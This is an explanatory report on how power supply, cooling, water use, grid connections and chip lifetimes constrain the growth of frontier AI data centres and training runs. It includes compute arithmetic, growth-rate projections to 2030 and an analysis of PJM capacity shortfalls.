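# How electricity, cooling water and chip replacement limit the pace of frontier AI development

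## What a frontier data centre needs: electricity, cooling and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers do this work in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that run day and night. Even with excellent researchers and plenty of money, a developer cannot train a bigger model until the chips have been made and the building, electricity supply and cooling equipment are in place. The scale required makes this hard. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a Meta data centre whose first phase should open by early 2028 with a power capacity of 1.7 gigawatts (GW), about what Seattle draws at its peak.

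AI developers use computing power for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, around 10²⁶ FLOP for a recent frontier model. Experiments test ideas before training, and many of them fail. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

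The final training run uses a fairly small share of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments. Ostrovsky puts final runs below a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter digest of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report, quotes the agency as finding that the energy balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference". This can be consistent with the OpenAI figure, since the IEA looks at AI as a whole and OpenAI is one developer with an unusually large research programme. A power shortage therefore affects inference as well as training, and a developer that runs short has to choose between serving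 the customers who pay for the next site and training the next model.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because arithmetic does no mechanical work. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by 2027 a server rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and AI data centres have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. In modern data centres, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the hot parts and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. If the cooling fails, the chips have to slow down or shut off.

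Chips also need replacing, because some break and newer ones do more arithmetic with the same electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that an AI server has an average working life of five years. A developer therefore has to keep buying chips just to maintain its computing capacity.

### From watts to training compute

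IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment itself draws, without cooling and other overhead. One line of multiplication links it to the size of a training run:

training compute = IT power × operations per second per watt × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here is the fraction of the chips' rated arithmetic that does useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and because runs stop when parts fail.

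If a site has 1 GW of IT power and its chips perform a round 10¹² operations per second per watt, it can do 10⁹ × 10¹² = 10²¹ operations per second at full rated speed. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10²⁰ per second, so a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) performs about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Real chips do somewhat better than the round figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns 2,090 watts of IT power to each GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, including its share of server and network power. It counts one GB200 as 2.53 of Nvidia's older H100s, and rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 is therefore rated at 2.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt. The same site, now with about 480,000 GB200s, would reach 8.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its 100 days. H100s, at 1,453 watts each, would reach only 4.7 × 10²⁷ on the same electricity, so installing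 newer chips can partly substitute for adding power.

Using the 8-bit rating makes the result slightly too high, because developers also train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but runs at about half the speed. A run done entirely in 16-bit would lower the GB200 site's figure to about 4 × 10²⁷.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 1 GW site would do 17 times as much computation in 100 days. It would repeat Grok 4's training in six days, or twelve in 16-bit arithmetic.

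This gap is weaker evidence about the true frontier than it seems. Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from hints. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a fourfold range, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 already held the record when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened for forecasts in September 2025. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026, more likely because developers disclosed less than because runs stopped growing.

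The example also assumes that one run uses the entire site. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research, and less than a quarter of that half went to final runs, those runs used the equivalent of less than 0.24 GW.

A developer short of power can try to compensate by increasing the other terms in the multiplication, but only up to a point. Training runs can be made longer, but Epoch AI notes that many already exceed 100 days and expects the lengthening to slow, because the field moves so fast that developers want short cycles. Efficiency gains depend on the next generation of chips. Better software can raise utilisation, but even full utilisation would only multiply the result in the example by 2.5.

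The 40% utilisation used here is not interchangeable with the 80% that Smith and colleagues use to estimate the electricity use of training servers. A server can be busy, and draw power accordingly, while completing less than half of its rated arithmetic.

### Where the power goes

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power of a facility divided by its IT power. A PUE of 1.4 means every watt of computing needs another 0.4 watts for cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Operators usually quote a yearly average, but the peak value matters more for construction because a grid connection has to cover the worst hour.

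Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at peak draws 2.44 watts for every watt that goes to its AI chips. For each of those chip watts, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and links between chips. Switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14. Multiplying again by a peak PUE of 1.4 adds the power for everything that is not computing.

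So the chips use about 41% of the site's power, the rest of the server 22%, other IT equipment 9%, and cooling and the remaining overhead 29%. The example site, with 1 GW of IT power, draws 1.4 GW in total, of which about 570 megawatts (MW) reach the chips. Epoch AI does not separate cooling from the other overhead, though it calls cooling a substantial part. The ratios come largely from Nvidia's reference designs, and real sites will differ. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers alone vary in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

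When the grid connection limits a site, lowering its PUE (the ratio of total site power to the power used by computing equipment) allows more computing. A site with a 1 GW connection and a PUE of 1.4 has about 710 MW for computing. If better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.2, the site has about 830 MW, and every training run can be 17% larger without a new power line.

Cooling a data centre by evaporating water saves electricity. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site consumes per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. At an illustrative WUE of 1, a site with a 1 GW IT load would consume 24 million litres a day. Dry cooling brings WUE close to zero but needs more electricity.

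### How long each part takes to build

These parts take very different amounts of time to build or deliver. Most of the following table comes from the research arm of Rabobank, a Dutch bank, which compares build times in the United States, and from *The IEA Weighs in*, which reports the IEA's lead times for equipment.

| Part | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1–2 years' wait for high-end memory | *The IEA Weighs in* |
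| Building | 1–2 years | Rabobank, US |
| Grid connection | 3–7 years | Rabobank, US |
| Power plant | 3–7 years for a large gas turbine; 90 days for fuel cells | Rabobank, US |
| Water works | No general figure; depends on the town's spare capacity | |

New electricity supply can take years to build and connect. American power plants that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Fortune (2026). That figure is for power plants, but data centres need the electricity they supply. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. Tom's Hardware reported that manufacturers were scheduling many new turbine orders for delivery between 2028 and 2030.

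Some data centres do come online quickly. Ostrovsky recounts that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. That site has a tenth of the fence power of the one in the example, and its speed shows what one determined buyer can do, but not that all buyers could do the same at once.

If a developer starts everything on the same day, the building will be ready within two years, but the grid connection will take three to seven. Chips installed with the building could therefore sit idle for up to five years, the whole working life that Smith and colleagues assume. A sensible developer orders the chips late, but then it has to apply for power years before it knows how much it will want. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would double six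 times during a five-year wait.

This mismatch of speeds causes most of the problems with electricity, cooling and chip replacement. Spending more shortens some of the waits, but it does little to shorten a queue that a utility processes in order.

### What a limit can do

Limits on power or water can raise the cost of computing, delay a data centre, move it elsewhere, or stop growth. People often call these limits a "bottleneck" for AI without saying which effect they mean. Each effect needs its own evidence, since a delay at one site, for example, doesn't show that growth has stopped.

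Generating power on site from gas raises costs. The IEA calculates that a data centre which wants a reliable supply from its own gas plant must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. The example site needs 1.4 GW, so it would have to build 1.8 to 2.4 GW of generators. Developers may well pay for this, because the rest of the data centre costs so much more. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's full report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt. That is five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear power plant. Ostrovsky reasonably concludes that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. But gas turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily quicker for data centres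 at scale. If it isn't, paying more would not avoid the delay.

Developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, wait an average of seven years for a 100 MW connection, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. A wait of constant length delays every site by the same amount, so growth can continue at its old rate once developers have learned to apply early. Growth slows if the wait keeps getting longer.

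A developer facing a long queue for a grid connection can also build elsewhere, and the IEA recommends putting new data centres where power and grid capacity are plentiful. A project that moves out of Virginia still adds to the world's data centres, so we can infer little about the total from a long queue in one place.

A shortage can stop growth only if it affects every location. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, currently comes closest. The IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, and developers cannot avoid it by building elsewhere. Even so, it only limits how many new chips can be made each year, so the total number of chips keeps rising.

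So far, these limits have changed the IEA's fastest scenario more than its central one. Between its 2025 and 2026 reports, the IEA scaled back its fastest near-term scenario because of physical constraints on construction, but its central projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 hardly moved, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. These projections cover data centres of every kind. Frontier sites are the largest and have the tightest schedules, so the limits could well affect them more.

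## How fast the electricity demand of frontier AI is growing

AI's electricity demand can mean the power used by one training run, by the largest single data centre, or by all AI data centres combined. Together, AI data centres use about 200 times as much power as the largest known training run, but the power used by the largest runs is growing faster. A growth rate measured for one of these quantities therefore can't be applied to another.

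### One run, one site, all sites

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW each, including cooling. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. The power draw of the largest runs grew 2.2x a year between 2018 and 2025. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, so the latest figure is more than a year old, but in July 2026 Ostrovsky said power draw was still roughly doubling every year. If that growth has continued, the largest run would draw roughly 400 to 600 MW by late 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

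The largest data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI puts its IT power at 1,246 MW. Total facility power is usually 20% to 50% higher, so the site may need 1.5 to 1.9 GW. The largest site changes often. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind the 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is too imprecise to establish which site is larger. The trend is more certain, with the record doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3x a year.

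Epoch AI finds that computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, while its power has grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity per unit of power has therefore grown 1.4x a year, which matches the improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI measures separately. Chips also make a large difference between sites. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a quarter more computing capacity than New Carlisle but uses a fifth less power.

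The sites now under construction would not keep up this pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, whereas doubling every ten months from the current record would give more than 4,000 MW by then. But Epoch AI counts only projects that have broken ground, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a larger site could still be built by then.

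Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then multiplies the sum by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site. This assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, but AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

AI data centre power worldwide in late 2026 can be estimated from the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Its 99 sites have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Dividing 20.4 GW by 0.44 gives about 46 GW. This estimate is crude, because 13 sites were added between the two counts and older chips use more power for the same computing. Still, growth from 30 GW to 46 GW in eleven months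 is about 1.6x a year, the same rate as in Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*. Ostrovsky gives a higher rate, with data centre power roughly doubling every year.

A frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing while it lasts, according to *AI in 2030*. If the power of the largest run grows 2.2x a year and total AI power grows 1.6x, that share would reach about 12% after five years. The largest run can therefore keep growing faster than the total for years, but it leaves a smaller share of the chips for other uses.

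### What drives the growth of training compute

The growth rate of training compute is the product of the growth rates of power, operations per watt, utilisation and run length. EPRI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. *AI in 2030* gives 4x to 5x. If power grows 2x a year and operations per watt grow 1.4x, together they account for 2.8x. Utilisation and run length must then contribute another 1.5x for compute to grow 4.2x, or 1.8x for it to grow 5x.

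Longer training runs supply most of the missing 1.5x. Run length has grown by about 50% a year among frontier models since 2018, which would account for all of it, and by 26% a year in a broader set of notable models since 2010. To reach 5x, developers would need a further 1.2x to 1.4x every year from better utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit.

The table gives EPRI's estimates for each factor.

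| Factor | Recent growth | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest run | 2.2x a year | Depends on supply |
| Chip efficiency | 1.26x to 1.4x a year | No physical limit for at least a decade |
| Length of run | 1.26x to 1.5x a year | 14–15 months at most |
| Lower precision | A step from 16-bit to 8-bit | Up to 2x, once |
| Utilisation | No clear trend; now 30–40% | About 3x in theory, once |

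Run length will probably stop growing first. A 100-day run would reach 400 days in less than four years if run length grew by 50% a year, and in six years if it grew by 26%. A run longer than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish on the same day with a better model. Since developers want short cycles, EPRI assumes that run length will grow by only 10% to 20% a year.

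Lower precision and better utilisation bring one-time gains. A complete switch to 8-bit training would at best double the speed, a gain of 15% a year if spread over five years. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8-bit precision.

Chip efficiency can keep improving, but the 1.4x rate may be optimistic for the newest chips. It is based on nine widely used AI chips, while a larger set of 47 gives 1.26x. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more operations per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That is an improvement of 27% a year.

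If all the one-off gains ran out and runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only 2.8x a year at the current growth rates of power and efficiency. To keep it growing 4.2x a year, developers would have to triple the power draw of the largest run every year.

Published data on training runs don't show whether training compute is still growing 5x a year in 2026. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, eight times as much as Grok 4. No one has published an estimate of a run that large, but developers are secretive, so this is only weak evidence that growth has slowed.

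Data centres are harder to hide than training runs, so their capacity can be used to estimate how fast training compute is growing. The largest data centre had the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.475 million. If the largest training run keeps using the same share of the largest data centre, and runs get 10% to 20% longer each year, training compute grows 3.6x to 3.9x a year. For it to grow 5x a year, runs would have to get 50% longer each year. The evidence from 2026 is therefore more consistent with growth of about 4x a year than 5x.

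### Projections to 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI project that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They start from about 100 MW in early 2025 and divide the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and run length. To allow for uncertainty, they repeat the calculation many times with growth rates drawn at random from plausible ranges. In most results, power grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year. After five years, the faster rate leads to about four times as much power as the slower one.

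The upper end of the projection assumes that when training runs stop getting longer, developers will build bigger clusters to keep compute growing at its old rate. EPRI says they may instead accept slower growth. The projection also leaves out limits on the electricity supply.

EPRI projects how much capacity all AI data centres in the United States will have in 2030, starting from 5 GW in 2025. Extending the recent trend in installed chips gives 60 GW, and assuming an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. If spending on AI data centres kept growing 40% a year, capacity would reach 50 GW. Even if spending grew only 5% a year, capacity would reach 30 GW, because current spending already pays for about 10 GW of new capacity worldwide each year.

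Ostrovsky's newer extrapolation for the United States is 100 GW, partly because it starts from a higher estimate of AI capacity. EPRI assumed about 10 GW worldwide in 2025, while Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW for the end of that year. Growth of 1.6x or even 2x a year can't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's newer count also covers more chip manufacturers and allows for more overhead per chip.

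*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), bases its estimate of power demand on projected capital spending. It calculates how many chips the money would buy as prices fall, and then how much power those chips would need as efficiency improves. It also assumes that chips are retired over five years.

Three CSIS scenarios differ in how long the investment boom that began in 2023 lasts: two years, like the dot-com boom; five, like the spread of the personal computer; or eight or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution. In the longest boom, the power demand of generative AI in the United States grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. This would cost $2.35 trillion and use 15% to 50% of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. CSIS thinks finance and chip production could support this growth, and considers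 electricity the most serious obstacle. The two-year scenario already looks wrong, because Epoch AI found that investment in AI computing infrastructure had doubled as a share of American GDP, to 1.4%, by the first quarter of 2026.

Another approach is to count planned data centres. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres of all kinds in the United States will use 9–17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. In the medium scenario, which includes all projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, the projection is 13%.

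The research firm BloombergNEF uses both approaches. Its forecast of US data-centre demand in 2030 is 118 GW based on planned data centres and 42 GW higher based on chip deliveries, Utility Dive reported in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's 2024 study, which was based on equipment shipments, projected that US data centres would need 74 to 132 GW in 2028.

| Projection for 2030 | What it counts | Amount |
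|---|---|---|
| EPRI with Epoch AI, 2025 | One training run, peak | 4–16 GW |
| EPRI with Epoch AI, 2025 | US AI data centres, capacity | 30–70 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | US AI data centres | 100 GW |
| CSIS, longest boom | US generative AI, capacity | 84 GW |
| EPRI, 2026 | All US data centres, average draw | 45–94 GW |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | All US data centres, capacity | 118–160 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 950 TWh a year, or 108 GW on average |

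The projections differ partly because they measure different things. The gigawatts in EPRI's 2026 scenarios match its percentages only if they are averages over the year. An average of 94 GW over a year is about 820 TWh, or around 17% of American electricity. BloombergNEF counts installed capacity, which is much larger than average use. By its count, American data centres had 47 GW installed at the end of 2025, while EPRI's figure for 2024 is 21 to 22 GW.

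Other differences are real disagreements. In the IEA-based outlook described by Our World in Data, AI accounts for about half of data centre electricity in 2030. Half of the IEA's 950 TWh is an average of 54 GW worldwide. Ostrovsky's 100 GW in the United States alone, used at the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, would average 60 to 80 GW. That is more than the IEA-based figure for the whole world, so the two can't both be right. Ostrovsky's figure extends the current trend, while the IEA also considers how fast builders can work.

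Nobody knows how many of the planned data centres will exist by 2030. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. BloombergNEF considered a 1 GW project large a year ago and now tracks more than 70 projects of at least that size, some as large as 10 GW. Whether a few such projects go ahead can noticeably change a forecast, and published estimates of American capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 GW.

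### Training, experiments and inference

The split among training, experiments and inference affects where electricity is needed. A large training run needs many closely connected chips, usually at one site or a few, while developers can spread inference over many sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI power.

Companies differ a lot in how they divide AI electricity use between training and inference. According to figures published in 2022, Google used 60% of its machine learning energy for inference and 40% for training, while Facebook divided its AI power capacity into 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. These figures predate the boom in large language models, so they are a poor guide to frontier developers today.

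OpenAI seems to have shifted its computing spending towards inference. EPRI cites a report that the company expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, making inference a third of the total. Epoch AI estimates that inference's share was about half by 2025. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 2024 figures were projections and spread the cost of research computing over several years.

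Reasoning models, which do more computation before answering, increase demand for inference. They also need extra training, and a developer with many users has reason to spend more on training if it makes each answer cheaper. Erdil (2024), in a theoretical analysis that EPRI cites, therefore expects developers to use similar amounts of computing for training and inference. EPRI expects inference's share to grow if training runs stop growing while use of AI keeps rising. Total electricity demand could then keep growing even if the largest sites did not.

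## Grid connections and firm generating capacity

Most American data centres still get their electricity from the public grid. To serve a new site, the grid needs enough wires and transformers to carry the power there, and enough power plants to produce it even in the hours of the year when supply is tightest. Both can take longer to build than the data centre.

PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest and the East Coast, ran into this problem early because its territory includes Northern Virginia. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), a new user that needs a gigawatt can appear within 12 to 18 months, while a gas plant to supply it now takes about 44 months to develop.

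### From request to power

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the developer now often has to post a large deposit or commit to paying for power it may not use. Texas also requires a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the applicant controls the land. Such conditions discourage speculative requests, which are a serious problem in Texas. Large users there had asked for more than 410 GW by April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis.

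Engineers then simulate the grid with the new user added to find which lines and substations it would overload. PJM says it now needs one to two years to process a new power plant's application. In November 2026 it proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The review would cover users of 50 MW or more, and PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). A developer that applied then would get its results in late 2028 at the earliest.

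PJM was responding to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which in June 2026 told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the six proposals use similar tools but differ on costs, on when operators may cut a user's supply, and on whether a project must supply its own power. Developers will therefore still face different rules in each region.

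If the study finds an overload, the utility may have to build new lines or substations before it can supply the site in full. This construction is often the slowest step. A delayed line can also affect a whole region. PJM reports that delays to one 500-kilovolt line, Chanceford–Doubs, significantly affected how much generating capacity its Virginia and mid-Atlantic zones could import.

The connection also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the main production lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are fully booked for the next three to four years. One small part can also delay a transformer. Suppliers quote three to five years to deliver the insulated bushings for the tap changer, the device that adjusts the transformer's voltage. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant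 in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

Equipment shortages make utilities' promises unreliable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then postpones it to 2029 because it can't get transformers and circuit breakers sooner. Large developers protect themselves by ordering this equipment long before they start building, and some buy from Chinese manufacturers.

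Finally, the region needs enough power plants to serve the new user. PJM's application queue used to be a major obstacle. Plants that could open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, before the AI boom. PJM says the obstacle now lies outside its queue, because about 57 GW of projects have completed its studies and either signed a connection agreement or received an offer of one. PJM has an interest in saying so, since critics blame its queue for the shortage. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, which shows that the grid operator's approval is not enough to get a plant built. Developers also need local permits, which account for 29% of the changes to construction milestones that PJM has recorded since 2023.

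| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1–2 years for a power plant | PJM |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years, advanced economies | IEA |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years, up from 18 months | PJM |
| Other critical electrical equipment | Mostly over 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years, up from 18 months | PJM |
| Complete gas plant | 44 months, up from 24 | PJM |
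| Efficient combined-cycle gas plant | 4–6 years in some regions | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Whole grid connection | 3–7 years; 7–10 in several cities | Rabobank; Knuhtsen and colleagues |

Some steps can overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of these times. For example, a developer can order transformers during the study. But it can't easily speed up the construction of a line that crosses other people's land.

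### Firm capacity

A power plant's rated output is what it can produce in good conditions. Grid operators also have to plan for times like a freezing winter morning before sunrise, so they credit each plant with its firm capacity, the amount they can count on when the grid is under the most stress.

PJM calculates the credit using effective load carrying capability (ELCC). PJM models supply and demand hour by hour, including the risk that many plants fail together in extreme weather, then measures how much one more megawatt of each kind of plant would reduce the risk of a shortage. A credit of 75% means 1,000 MW of rated capacity counts as 750 MW of firm capacity.

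The table combines PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* with the longer outlook in its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*.

| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2031/32 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 14% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
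| Four-hour batteries | 59% | 59% | 57% | 34% | 19% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 34% | 37% | 41% | 18% |
| Gas turbine | 62% | 67% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 79% | 78% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

Each new solar panel adds less firm capacity as developers build more of them, because all the panels in a region produce power at about the same time. Once they cover demand in the sunny hours, the remaining risk of a shortage is after dark, when more panels can't help. PJM also expects its winter peak to grow faster than its summer peak, and winter demand peaks around dawn, when panels produce little power.

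Batteries lose value for a similar reason. A four-hour battery can cover a shortage of up to four hours. Once the grid has enough of these batteries, the remaining shortages are longer, so adding more four-hour batteries helps less. Longer-duration batteries start with a higher capacity credit, but it also falls as more are added.

The evidence for falling capacity credits is stronger for solar than for batteries. PJM has halved solar's credit in four years, while the credit for four-hour batteries has barely changed. The steep fall in the battery credit after 2029/30 is a projection that PJM calls non-binding, and it depends on a vendor's forecast of which plants will open and close.

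Gas plants don't get full credit either, because they can break down or run out of fuel. For 2029/30, PJM credits an ordinary gas turbine with 59% of its rated output and one that can also burn oil with 76%. This suggests that unreliable gas supply explains much of the ordinary turbine's reduced credit.

### Headroom, with PJM as an example

Headroom is the firm capacity that a region has left for new users:

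headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

Accredited supply is the total firm capacity of all plants. The reserve covers breakdowns and unexpectedly high demand. PJM aims for a reserve large enough to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years.

PJM buys most of its firm capacity in auctions. Its December 2025 auction covers the year starting in June 2027. PJM bought 134,478 MW, and utilities that supply their own capacity committed another 11,299 MW, for a total of 145,777 MW (PJM, *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report*, 2025).

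PJM sets its reserve target in rated capacity, so the supply figure needs converting before the subtraction. Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, gives an average credit of 77.2% for all plants and a forecast peak of 164,579 MW. Dividing 145,777 by 0.772 gives about 188,830 MW of rated capacity. The required reserve is 20% of the peak, or 32,916 MW. The result is:

188,830 − 164,579 − 32,916 = −8,665 MW

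PJM reports a slightly smaller gap of 8,526 MW because it also counts customers who have agreed to use less power when prices are high. Measured as firm capacity, the shortfall is about 6.5 GW. PJM's reserve is 14.8% of peak demand for the whole region and 14.4% for the part that relies on the auction, below the 20% target.

Demand grew much faster than supply. PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by 5,250 MW from the previous auction, mostly because of large new users, while new and upgraded plants added 774 MW of firm capacity. A price cap excluded offers totaling 810 MW, an eighth of the shortfall. PJM argues that the cap also discourages investment, so its full effect may be larger.

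PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the shortfall in the next auction at 6,831 MW, no better than in the previous one. PJM bought 3.7 GW more capacity than the year before, mainly because it credited existing plants with more firm capacity and more of them took part. New and upgraded plants added only 525 MW.

A single frontier data centre with 1 GW of IT power would need about 1.3 GW of firm capacity, 2.5 times what the new and upgraded plants provide. It would draw 1.4 GW in total, and for 2028/29 PJM requires 0.94 MW of firm capacity for each megawatt of peak demand. That requirement is the peak plus the reserve, or 1.2 MW, multiplied by an average credit of about 78%. A combined-cycle gas plant would have to be rated at 1.7 GW to supply the 1.3 GW. Solar panels would have to be rated at 13 GW, and their credit would probably fall before developers had built that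 many.

PJM says that negative headroom would force it to operate with smaller reserves and more risk. Blackouts would not necessarily follow, and utilities would not have to refuse new data centres. PJM proposed cutting power first to new large users that had not arranged matching generation, which would have shifted more of the risk to them. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). State officials must decide who loses power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Until they do, existing customers share the risk that new data centres create.

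### National supply and China

SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States adds about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, and expects this to exceed 20 GW by the end of the decade. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast when new plants will open and estimate how much of each plant's capacity will count as firm in its region. They expect developers to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but these provide much less firm capacity than their rated capacity. New gas plants will add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027.

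The same analysis projects that American data centres will add 21 GW of demand in 2026, and the new firm capacity also has to serve factories and other users. According to its estimates, national headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

SemiAnalysis sells the models behind these estimates, so readers without access can't check most of the inputs. Official assessments also point to shortfalls, but they give less support for the forecast's date. PJM's auctions confirm a shortfall for 2027/28, though these cover only one region. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's grid. Its 2025 assessment, as cited by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, found that 13 of 23 areas in North America face shortfalls at some point in the next decade. Some regions could therefore run short in 2027 while others still have spare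 capacity.

Growth rates alone can exaggerate the problem. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown 2% a year. Data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth uses about 1% of the whole grid each year, or half of what the grid adds. But AI data centres now grow much faster than 19% a year, and much of the new grid capacity is solar, which adds little firm power.

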